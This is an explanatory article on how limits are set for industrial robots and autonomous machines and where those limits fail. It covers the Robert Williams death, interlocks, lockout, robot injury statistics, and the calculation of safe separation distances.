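# Autonomous machines in construction, manufacturing and the trades: how their limits are set and where those limits fail

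## What does it mean to set a boundary for an autonomous machine?

In industry, an autonomous machine does physical work without a person controlling each movement. A boundary is any limit on where such a machine may go, under what conditions, how fast and with how much force it may move, and who may command it. Physical barriers and software enforce some of these limits, but others are only written in procedures and depend on people following them.

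Autonomous machines take many forms. Fixed robot arms weld, paint and stack from one spot on the factory floor. Driverless vehicles carry parts between workstations, and autonomous earthmovers, such as haul trucks and excavators, work at mines and construction sites. Humanoid robots, with two arms and usually two legs, have recently arrived in factories. Software agents are AI programs that plan a series of steps and issue commands, and they have physical effects once a company connects them to plant controls. No agreed definition of "robot" covers all of these. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a study for the US government's workplace safety research institute, had to search death records by keyword because the official injury codes have no category for robots alone.

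### The death of Robert Williams

In January 1979 a storage machine at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. Layne counts his death as the first robot-related death in the United States. The five-storey machine used one-ton carts with mechanical arms to move castings on and off racks. According to trial testimony reported in *Family of robot victim wins suit* (Associated Press, in The Michigan Daily, 1983), the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. Someone asked Williams to climb up and get parts himself, and while he was on the rack, a cart's arm hit him in the head.

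Judge Sullivan (1987), writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, gives a slightly different account, in which Williams had entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The newspaper gives the date as 25 January, while the court gives it as 26 January. The machine kept working. According to Layne, nobody found Williams for another 30 minutes.

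His family sued the Litton division that had designed and built the system. They claimed that the system had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn that it was approaching, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983. Litton's spokesman insisted that the equipment was not at fault, and the company later settled for less without admitting negligence.

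Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had agreed to train its workers on the system and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. Litton alleged that on the day Williams died, the lockout was off and he had not been trained. No court fully heard those allegations. The Court of Appeals rejected the claim on legal grounds, and Sullivan remarked that the trial evidence had not supported Litton's claim to be free of fault. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Justice Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, upheld the result because a manufacturer sued for its own negligence could not recover the money from the employer without an express contract allowing it. But if Litton's account of the agreement is right, a rule that would have saved Williams already existed, and the carts could move whether or not anyone followed it.

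### Intended and actual permission

Two terms describe that gap. The *intended permission* is what the operator, meaning the company that runs the machine at its site, believes the machine is allowed to do, as written in the company's plans, procedures and training. The *actual permission* is what the machine's hardware, software and site conditions let it do at a given moment. According to Litton, the intended permission at Flat Rock was that no cart moved while a person was in the racks. The machine kept working for half an hour, which suggests that the actual permission was wider and that, with the lockout off, the carts could run even when someone was in their way.

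A simple invented case shows how the two come apart. A robot arm stacks boxes inside a fence with one gate. According to the written procedure, the gate is locked whenever the arm runs automatically, so nobody can be inside. The gate has an interlock, a device that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when a gate or guard is open. The interlock sends the control system one signal with two values, "closed" and "open", and the condition for movement comes down to this:

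*arm may move = automatic mode selected AND gate signal reads "closed" AND no stop awaiting reset*

Neither a lock nor a person appears in that line. As long as the gate is shut and everyone is outside, the logic matches the procedure, possibly for years. Once the latch wears out, the gate is closed but no longer locked. The signal still reads "closed", and a cleaner can pull the gate open and step through while the arm is at full speed. The signal then changes and the arm brakes, but braking takes time and distance, and a designer who counted on the lock may have put the fence too close to the arm.

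If the gate now swings shut behind the cleaner, the signal reads "closed" again and the arm stays still only until someone presses the reset button. A colleague outside may press it without seeing anyone inside. The danger is common enough that Part 2 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has a separate clause on preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space (ISO, 2025). In the worst case, the gate is open while the signal reads "closed", either because the switch has failed or because someone has fitted a bypass, which is anything that makes a safeguard report a safe state when it is unsafe. The arm then works at full speed beside an open gate, and the control room display looks normal.

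Actual permission can also be narrower than intended permission. A scanner that registers drifting dust as a person will stop a robot arm that was allowed to move. These stops reduce output without hurting anyone, but someone may get tired of them and disable the scanner, which could put people at risk.

An operator cannot tell from its own documents what a machine is actually allowed to do. Someone has to open the safety gate while the robot arm is running, with nobody in reach, and see what happens. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety regulator's manual for inspectors, says the operator needs a formal check that each protective measure works as the risk assessment assumed, and that trusting the integrator or looking over the installation is not enough.

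### Four kinds of limit

One kind of boundary limits where a machine can move. OSHA describes the space around a robot arm as a set of nested volumes. The maximum space is everything that the arm, its tool and the part it carries could reach. Limiting devices, such as a steel stop on a joint, reduce this to the restricted space. Its edge is where the arm comes to rest, which is some way beyond the point where the device trips. For example, an arm that welds car doors next to a walkway can have a stop bolted to its base so that it cannot swing over the walkway, whatever its program contains. The operating space is the smaller volume that the program uses. A safeguarded space surrounds the hazard, and the operator either keeps people out of it or relies on sensors that stop or slow the machine when someone enters. Someone who watches the arm for ten minutes sees at most the operating space.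 OSHA warns that complex programs often include rare movements, so the observer may be standing in a spot that the arm reaches only once a shift.

**Operating mode.** A mode is a selected state, such as automatic or manual at reduced speed, that determines what the machine may do. To teach a robot arm a new path, a programmer turns a key to manual. The arm then moves only while she holds a switch on her handset in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or clenches her hand. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the mode selector should lock in each position, for instance with a removable key. Access codes that restrict the robot's functions can replace the key.

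A boundary can limit a robot arm's speed and force. In manual mode the arm may travel at no more than 250 millimetres (10 inches) per second, slow enough for a person to move out of the way. Some installations permit contact. An arm that hands parts to a worker at a bench can move so gently, and stop so quickly when it touches her, that a bump does not injure her. OSHA notes that such arms usually run at much lower speeds and loads than they are capable of. They could still hurt someone if their settings allowed it. Where safety depends on a low speed, OSHA therefore expects a separate safety function (a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury) to monitor that the arm does not exceed that speed.

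One kind of boundary limits who can command the machine. If a programmer is inside the fence with her handset and a colleague presses "start" at the main panel, the robot should not start. Engineers call this single point of control, which means that when one source has command of the robot, no other source can start or override it. ISO (2025) lists it among the safety functions in Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, and Part 2 has further clauses on local and remote control. Every new connection to a machine, whether to a control room, a supplier's service desk or a software agent, adds a possible source of commands.

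The limits depend on one another. The programmer is working inside the fence, so the limit on place no longer protects her, and the limits on mode, speed and authority have to make up for it. If the speed limit fails without anyone noticing, she is beside an arm that can move at full speed, with no fence between them.

### Who sets the limits

The manufacturer decides how far the arm can reach, how fast it can go and which safety functions it offers. ISO treats this bare robot as "partly completed machinery". The integrator is the firm that completes it by adding the tool, the fence and the sensors, and by choosing the settings of the safety functions. OSHA makes the integrator responsible for ensuring that a documented risk assessment exists before the installation goes into service. The operator then accepts the installation, keeps it in the condition that passed the tests, writes the procedures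 and trains the staff. Some companies integrate their own robots, and OSHA holds them to the integrator's duties as well. The site supervisor decides who goes in, when, and under what permit. Supervisors can usually change very little about the machine, so they have to manage people's behaviour instead.

Much of the risk arises after a robot leaves the factory that made it. The same arm can handle a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt, to use ISO's examples. OSHA considers separate risk assessments necessary even for two identical robots in one plant, because one may stand by a wall and the other by a walkway. For the same reason, ISO has dropped the phrase "collaborative robot" from Part 2 of the standard. A company can show that a robot is safe for people to work alongside only for a particular use, with its tool, part and surroundings.

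Because the work is divided this way, each party may assume that another has dealt with a hazard. Sullivan treated the parties' duties as separate in the Williams case. A manufacturer must not put a defective product on the market, an employer must supervise and instruct the people who work with it, and meeting one duty does not discharge the other. To help with the handover, the operator can record a checksum, a short code computed from the safety settings, and compare it at each inspection. A different code shows that the settings have changed since the last inspection, but the comparison can't show whether the original settings were right.

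### Stopping a machine and locking it out

A *protective stop* halts the machine automatically, for example when a gate opens or a scanner detects a leg. An *emergency stop* happens when a person presses a button. ISO 10218 also includes a *normal stop*, which the safety-software firm IBF Solutions says is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. All three leave the machine connected to its energy supply.

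In *lockout*, a worker isolates the machine from its energy sources, for example by opening a disconnect switch, and locks the switch in that position for as long as the work lasts. The US rule, in eCFR's *29 CFR 1910.147*, requires a device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy" and expressly excludes push buttons and selector switches. Switching a machine off or hitting its emergency stop therefore does not amount to lockout, as J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* points out for employers. A button acts through a control circuit, and a fault or another person can undo what it did, whereas no signal can turn the motors while the supply is physically disconnected and the switch is padlocked.

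A stopped machine can still be dangerous because it may start again. During what OSHA calls a safety-rated monitored stop, the motors stay powered so that work can resume quickly, and the robot may restart by itself once its sensors detect that the space is empty. To someone standing next to it, it looks the same as a robot with no power. In one accident OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. In another, a colleague accidentally tripped a power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the worker's hand. Layne mentions a person who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them.

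A machine can still be dangerous after its power is cut. Springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders hold energy after the current is off, and an arm held up by hydraulic pressure can fall if the pressure is lost. The US rule therefore counts a machine with stored energy as energized. A neighbouring robot could also still be running, and its reach may overlap with that of the stopped machine.

Some jobs, such as teaching a robot arm a path or tracing certain faults, require power, so workers cannot do them under lockout. OSHA recommends manual mode for these jobs but warns that some of the safeguards that protect people during automatic operation may then be inactive.

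### The order of preference among safeguards

Safety engineers rank protective measures, starting with removing the hazard by design. Where that is impossible, they put a guard or a protective device between the hazard and people. Warnings, procedures, training and protective clothing come last and deal with the risk that remains. In the robot industry's three-step version of this ranking, the manufacturer and the integrator are mainly responsible for the earlier steps, and the operator handles what is left. OSHA wants companies to turn to procedures and protective equipment only after they have exhausted the other options. Chains, flashing lights and horns count only as "awareness devices", for use alongside other safeguards. Procedures rank below removing the hazard because they depend on people following them every time, including when a new hire is on the night shift and the line is losing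 money.

The first choice at Flat Rock would have been to remove the reason to climb into the racks, through reliable part counts or a way to get castings out from the edge. The second would have been a gate at each level that cut power to the carts when it opened. A horn and a training course would have come third. Ford's alleged promises to train people and to keep them out unless the lockout was on both belong to this third group. Lockout isolates a machine more completely than any other measure, but a person has to apply the lock, and OSHA lists lockout procedures among the administrative controls, next to signs. Litton had supplied a lockout system with the storage machine, and by its own account that system was off when Williams went in.

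## How often do these machines hurt people, and what were the people doing?

In US records, robots kill one or two workers in an average year, and more than half of those workers were doing maintenance on the robot when they died. Non-fatal injuries are much more common, but their rate is hard to establish because injury records seldom identify robots reliably and do not show how long people spend near them.

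### Deaths

Layne's count covers 1992 to 2017 and draws on the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states try to record every death from an injury at work. Each entry combines sources such as death certificates, news reports and government files, and includes a short account of what happened. Layne searched those accounts for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He would count a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot. He left out entries that mentioned robots only as part of someone's usual job.

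The search found 41 deaths, 34 involving fixed robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the account described a robot moving under its own power and making direct contact with the person. Manufacturing accounted for 32 of the deaths, including 12 at makers of cars and other transport equipment. The number of deaths hardly changed over time, with seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. For comparison, the National Safety Council, a US safety charity, reports 5,190 fatal work injuries from all causes in 2021 alone.

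Layne believes he missed some deaths. His search could have missed an account that called the machine a "manipulator", for example. His own institute, NIOSH, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, 20 more than he found, over a period two years shorter. A different list of search words or a stricter check of each account could explain the difference. With numbers this small, a decision about what counts as a robot can change the total by half. Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023.

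### Injuries that people survived

In OSHA's Severe Injury Reports, employers describe accidents in which a worker was hospitalised, lost an eye or had an amputation. Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022 (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2024). Fixed robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A sensor that detects a standing person may miss a hand, and Sanders and colleagues concluded that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs.

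These reports cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, because the other 22 run their own workplace safety programmes, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which used the same files. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, puts the 2024 total at 9,034 reports across all industries and cites OSHA's estimate that federal enforcement covers about half of US workers. Sanders and colleagues found roughly ten robot accidents a year, which would be about one in a thousand of these reports.

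Insurance claims include the cuts and bruises that never reach OSHA. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, ran a keyword search on the records of Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two thirds of the state's workers, and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and judged how likely it was to involve a robot, which left 1,076 claims. Fixed robots accounted for 87% of them and mobile robots for 6%; the remaining accounts were too vague to classify. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Six claims for permanent total disability made up almost half of the $8.3 million total cost.

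Many of these injuries have little to do with a robot's boundary. Contact with an object or equipment caused 58% of the claims. Strains and similar injuries, such as a bad back from loading parts, made up 21%, and slips, trips and falls made up 11%. In 202 cases the robot had no power at the time. Construction companies filed only 15 claims in twenty years, and five falls accounted for 99% of their cost.

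How deadly robots appear depends heavily on which records are used. According to the Institute for Supply Management's *Robotics and Outdated Safety Protocols Can Put Warehouse Workers in Harm's Way* (2022), OSHA had 45 reported injury cases involving robots over 40 years, and 32 of them (71%) were fatal. In the Ohio claims, one case in 1,076 led to death benefits. The difference is most likely because government files include almost every death but almost no minor injuries, such as a bruised arm.

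Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but some of the fall could be part of a wider decline in injuries of all kinds. The National Safety Council reports that the US injury rate dropped from 8.9 per 100 workers in 1992 to 2.7 in 2021. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for robot claims because they did not have reliable employee numbers for every company.

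Their data also show that sorting claims by industry can hide factory injuries. The service sector accounted for 158 claims, 114 of them from temporary employment agencies. Ninety-eight of those agency workers were hurt while working in manufacturing settings.

### The task under way

The accounts Layne read mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths (59%). Seventeen of those accounts describe the job, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. The true share may well be higher, because Layne could count maintenance only where the account mentioned it. The share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but maintenance may not have become more dangerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave its staff much more room to write the accounts from 2011, and Layne warns that the later ones are more detailed.

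*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers a larger set of accidents, 369 that injured workers in Korea between 2009 and 2019, drawn from labour ministry statistics and investigation reports. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gives a separate but consistent total of 355 injuries from 2011 to 2020. About half of the 369 accidents crushed or trapped someone, and hands and fingers were injured most often.

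Maintenance accounts for 43% of the Korean accidents, installation and preparation for 11%, and operation for 46%. Lee and colleagues explain that the operation accidents happened during abnormal jobs, such as checking whether products were coming out right or pulling out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Layne treats clearing a jam as maintenance, so his percentages and the Korean ones are not directly comparable. Still, both sets of records describe people who went close to a robot because something needed fixing or checking. The Shizuoka Labor Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a regional list of fatal accidents in Japan, includes a similar case in which an agency worker on a welding line had leaned in between a transfer robot and a fixture to check the equipment.

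Less serious injuries seem to come more often from ordinary production. In Ohio, welders filed 123 claims and labourers and material handlers 108, against 56 for industrial machinery mechanics. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of all claims as "collaborative", which probably means that someone was working with the robot, for example by feeding parts to a welding arm, and not that the arm was designed for safe contact. The claims start in 2001, but Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for arms designed for such contact to 2012 and 2016. None of these studies measured how much time people spend on each task, so they cannot compare the hourly risk of repair with that of loading.

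Accidents can also be sorted by what went wrong between the person and the machine. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* applied network analysis to 303 accident reports and found seven recurring patterns, including unexpected activation, faulty commands, and errors in sensors and signals. In such accidents, the machine can be allowed to do more than the people near it believe.

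The official cause of an accident tends to be the worker's behaviour. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place. This classification describes what the worker did, but not whether an interlock should have stopped the robot when the worker came in.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

A count of accidents can rise while the risk falls. Suppose that a country's robot fleet grows over ten years as follows (the numbers are invented):

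| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Injuries | 10 | 15 |
| Injuries per 1,000 robots | 10 | 6 |
| Hours people spend inside the fences | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| Injuries per 1,000 hours inside | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Injuries have gone up by 50%, but injuries per robot have gone down by 40%. The newer robots jam less often, so people spend fewer hours inside the fences. If every injury happens there, an hour inside has become more than twice as dangerous.

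The real data do not contain the bottom two rows, and the row above them is mostly guesswork. Layne notes that worldwide installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, while US deaths stayed level. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell. But worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the number of robots running in US factories, and they don't measure how long people spent within a robot's reach. Lee and colleagues state that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but they don't adjust for numbers of robots either.

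The codes used to classify injuries have started to improve. From 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a revised system that gives more prominence to the difference between injuries in normal operation and those during maintenance or a malfunction. It also has a new code for "autonomous or robotic system failure", grouped with codes for safety equipment and other controls that failed to protect someone. A robot arm that follows its program correctly and crushes a technician has not obviously failed, so coders may not use the new code in the cases that matter most here. The revision also makes comparisons with years before 2023 unreliable.

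OSHA has begun to apply the same classification to employers' injury logs. It released the first coded set, for 2023, in December 2025, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Researchers may eventually be able to find robot injuries without guessing at keywords, but codes alone will not supply the details of an accident. NIOSH notes in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that injury databases also lack detailed information on how robot accidents happened.

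Near misses are almost entirely absent from injury data. If a gate fault lets a robot arm swing past a technician's head without hitting anyone, there is no hospital stay to report and no claim to file, even though the same fault could kill someone the following week. Companies may keep internal records of near misses, but they rarely publish them.

These records only partly cover driverless mining trucks and construction machines. US mines report accidents to a different regulator from factories, so a collision in a mine does not appear in OSHA's reports. Many people on building sites are self-employed, and the Ohio insurer does not cover them. There were also few construction robots from 2001 to 2020, so the low number of construction claims in Ohio is weak evidence that such robots are safe.

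### Do robots reduce injuries overall?

Counts of robot accidents cannot show whether automation makes work safer, because a robot can injure one person and spare several others years of heavy lifting. To find out, researchers need to compare all injuries, including those that don't involve a robot, in places with more and fewer robots.

Economists led by Gihleb compared robot use with workers' health in the United States and Germany. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes the US part, which used OSHA's injury data for individual workplaces from 2005 to 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a large difference for so few robots. According to Suresh and colleagues' summary, exposure to robots in Germany reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%.

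The US estimate may not apply to an ordinary workshop because the sample came from high-hazard industries, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*. The researchers also found no effect on more severe injuries. This would make sense if robots mostly take over repetitive and strenuous work, which causes many moderate injuries, but add a small risk of crushing someone. The data end in 2011, before mobile robots and unfenced robot arms became common.

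Smaller studies have found similar results. Suresh and colleagues cite a review of 63 cases in which small manufacturers installed robots or other automation as a health and safety measure, and report that automation usually reduced the risk factors for muscle and joint disorders. But companies that buy a robot to solve a safety problem are not typical buyers, and a case study cannot show what would have happened without the robot.

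International research cited by Suresh and colleagues found that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after industries adopted robots, then fell as safety regulation caught up. A plant may therefore be more dangerous just after it installs its first robots, even if automation reduces injuries in the long run.

Critics of warehouse automation argue that robots can also lead to injuries without touching anyone. When robots bring shelves to workers who used to walk to them, the workers walk less but may have to pick many more items an hour, and the extra strain can injure their shoulders and backs. A search for robot accidents would miss nearly all of these injuries. The Ohio claims cannot be used to test this argument, because only four of the 1,076 came from the whole transport, warehousing and utilities sector. A fair test would compare total injury rates at automated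 and conventional warehouses that handle similar goods, and account for how fast each one expects people to work.

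## How is a factory robot kept from striking people?

Most factory robots work behind a fence, and people are safe from them mainly because nobody is inside while they run at full speed. When a job needs a person and a robot in the same place, engineers fit sensors that stop or slow the robot when someone comes near, or they keep its speed and force low enough that a collision does not injure anyone. All of these methods depend on people being where the designer expected them.

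### A fenced cell, from the fence to the reset button

Suppose an arm lifts castings off a conveyor and loads them into a machine tool. The integrator puts the fence outside the restricted space, allowing for the gripper and the casting as well as the arm. Axelent, a maker of safety fencing, warns against relying on the fence to stop the arm, because a fast robot would deform even a strong fence. People can also push their fingers through the mesh, so Axelent wants at least 120 to 200 mm between the restricted space and the outside of the fence.

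The conveyor needs an opening in the fence, and one large enough for a casting may also let a person through. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They note that Part 2 has an annex on such openings, with drawings and principles for keeping a whole body out. A fence protects only the people outside it, and someone inside when the gate closes is worse off than with no fence, because the way out is shut.

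The gate has an interlock, a switch that detects when the gate is open. Epson's manual *Designing a Safe Robot System* describes it as an input that signals to the controller that someone may be inside. When the gate opens in automatic mode, the robot makes a protective stop. The gate must be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before anyone can reach it. A person walking briskly, at 1.6 metres per second, covers 0.64 m if the arm takes 0.4 seconds to react and brake, and 1.6 m if it takes a full second. According to Epson, the stopping time depends on the weight of the gripper and the part, the speed and acceleration settings, and the arm's posture. The gate may therefore be too close when the gripper is carrying a part, even if it is far enough away when the gripper is empty.

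OSHA describes an accident in which a worker entered a material-handling robot's restricted space while the robot was running automatically. The back of the robot's arm pinned the worker against a post, which the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA's list of possible causes includes guarding that let someone enter without triggering a protective stop, and the position of the pole, which created a place where a person could be crushed.

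After the gate has closed again, the person outside the cell has to press a reset button and then give a separate start command. The reset only allows the controller to accept that command. A manual for a safety system from the sensor maker SICK, hosted on ManualsHive, adds that the reset must take effect when the button is released, not while it is held down. A jammed or taped-down button therefore cannot keep resetting the cell.

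This step depends on the person at the button knowing that the cell is empty. Omron's *Let's Get Practical*, a guide from a maker of automation equipment, quotes the requirement that the controls have a "clear and unobstructed view of the safeguarded space". A look through the mesh may be enough in a small cell, but in a large one a colleague could be kneeling behind the machine tool. For cells with blind spots, Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes a second reset button inside the fence. A worker walks in, checks that nobody is behind the equipment, presses the inner button, leaves, and presses the outer one. This must be done within a set time because somebody else could enter after the check.

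A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, can replace the gate. It detects a person crossing the beams, but not someone who has walked through and is standing on the far side. Axelent therefore advises additional safety measures wherever a person can remain behind the detection device. One option is a scanner that monitors the floor inside the cell, provided it covers every corner.

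### Working inside the fence

OSHA expects every safeguard to be active and workers to have no access to the hazard while a robot runs in automatic mode. But DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, considers it unavoidable that people do some of the setting-up inside the safeguarded space. A programmer lining up a gripper with a casting, for example, often has to see the gap from close by. DGUV says that because people have to work inside the space, manufacturers build modes for setting up and programming into every bare robot.

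Manual mode at reduced speed is designed for work with a person within reach of the arm. The limit of 250 mm per second dates back to at least 1987, when OSHA (1987) cited it as the recommendation of the American standard of the time. If a programmer needs half a second to notice that the arm is coming towards her, it travels 12.5 cm at this speed, compared with a metre at 2 metres per second. The low speed helps only if she is watching the arm and has room to move away. Even a slow arm, if it is heavy, can crush someone against a wall, so OSHA also asks for adequate clearance around it.

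The programmer's handset has a three-position switch, called an enabling device, that can stop the robot when she notices a dangerous movement too late. The robot can move only while she holds the switch in the middle position, and she must still give a movement command. Releasing the switch stops the robot. Squeezing it fully does too, because a startled person may grip harder instead of letting go, and a two-position switch would then keep the robot running. OSHA notes that other equipment in the cell stops with the robot only if the integrator has connected it to the enabling device. Otherwise, the conveyor or a clamp can still move while her hand is off the switch.

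The switch protects its holder best. A maintenance worker in the cell with the holder depends on her noticing that he is in danger. OSHA describes an accident during programming in which the robot worked as its integrators had intended, but it moved in a way that was not expected and struck a worker. Possible causes were that the worker did not know the program, had no planned place to stand with a good view, or had no enabling device.

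A path that works at 250 mm per second may fail at production speed, for example because the part slips in the gripper. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore defines an optional high-speed manual mode. Hartmann and colleagues report that this mode is solely for checking programs and that the person must hold a three-position enabling device throughout. The programmer has less time to react than at low speed, so her position and her grip on the switch matter more. The new edition also requires each wireless handset to pair with a robot, identify which robot it controls and detect a lost signal. Otherwise, a programmer in one cell could move an arm in the next, where she cannot see whether anyone is nearby.

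### Sharing the space without a fence

ISO and OSHA describe four techniques for work without a fence. The simplest is *monitored standstill*, the new name for the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stops when a person enters but stays powered. A safety function checks that the robot does not move, and any movement triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop. Because the robot may restart by itself, the sensors have to keep detecting the person the whole time he is there. If he crouches below a scanner's beam, the controller treats him as having left. OSHA says companies must combine this technique with at least one of the others.

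In *hand guiding*, the worker moves the robot directly. OSHA's example is a worker who steers an arm to pick up a heavy box and place it on a truck. The arm carries the weight and moves only while he holds down a control. The designer knows where that worker is because his hand is on the control, but this doesn't protect a colleague on the other side of the box.

*Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot according to its distance from people, so it is never moving when someone touches it. *Power and force limiting* allows contact while the robot is moving, but requires the forces and pressures to stay below levels that cause injury.

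The same job can often use a fence or one of these techniques. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three designs for a robot that fastens collars on aircraft fuselages: a fenced robot, one with fixed sensors that keep it apart from people, and an autonomous robot whose safety zone moves with it. People work near the fuselage because some fasteners are hard for a machine to reach. The fence is the easiest of the three to check because its position does not depend on a sensor.

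### How far away a person has to be

For speed and separation monitoring, the engineer needs the *protective separation distance*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the definition from the ISO specification: it is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving part of the robot system that could hurt them. The formula is:

*S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*

- *Sh* is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the reaction time plus the stopping time.
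- *Sr* is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- *Ss* is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- *C*, the intrusion distance, is how far part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Zd* is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- *Zr* is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

In this example, a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds. The last three terms add up to 0.3 m. The second column of results shows the same arm at twice the speed, with the same braking strength. All values are illustrative.

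| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| *Sh*, person's movement | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m |
| *Sr*, robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
| *Ss*, robot while braking | 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 m |
| *C + Zd + Zr* | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **S** | **1.19 m** | **2.22 m** |

The braking distance quadruples because the arm moves twice as fast on average and takes twice as long to stop. The longer stop also gives the person more time to approach. An engineer who doubled the speed but left the stopping time at 0.3 seconds would calculate 1.44 m, which is almost 0.8 m too short.

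A controller that measures the distance continuously can use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed the arm may have at that moment. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes this approach. If *a* is the braking deceleration, *T* the reaction time, *vh* the person's speed and *A* the sum of the three allowances, the top speed of the robot is:

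*v = √(vh² + (aT)² + 2a(S − A)) − aT − vh*

The arm in the example brakes at 3.33 m/s². It may move at 1.33 m/s when a person is 1.5 m away, but must slow to about 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m. At 0.46 m it must be stopped, because the person could cover 0.16 m before the brakes engage, and the allowances account for the other 0.30 m. Many systems use fixed zones instead of a continuous calculation. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a system with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red zone.

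Each number in the formula can be wrong. The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines, and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that designers have to use it when the system does not measure the person's actual speed. It is a walking speed, and someone who runs, or trips and falls towards the robot, can be faster. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and a robot that brakes at a constant rate, the formula gives a distance of about 0.35 m, compared with about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s.

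The stopping distance depends on the load and posture, as it does in a fenced cell. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of a very quick robot that moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds over 50 mm. It would need a separation of only 0.236 m, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person. But a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 250 mm, so the 50 mm figure would need explaining before anyone relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. For a robot without them, the manufacturer must supply stopping data measured at 33%, 66% and 100% of its speed, load and reach.

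The allowances depend on the sensor. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and an outstretched hand may be well in front of them, so *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* bases the intrusion distance on how far a person can be expected to reach. The robot's position is usually known to about 0.1 mm, which is negligible, but the person's position is much less certain because the scanner has coarse resolution and there are errors in combining its measurements. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses sensing that can detect hands and sets the intrusion distance at 0.08 m.

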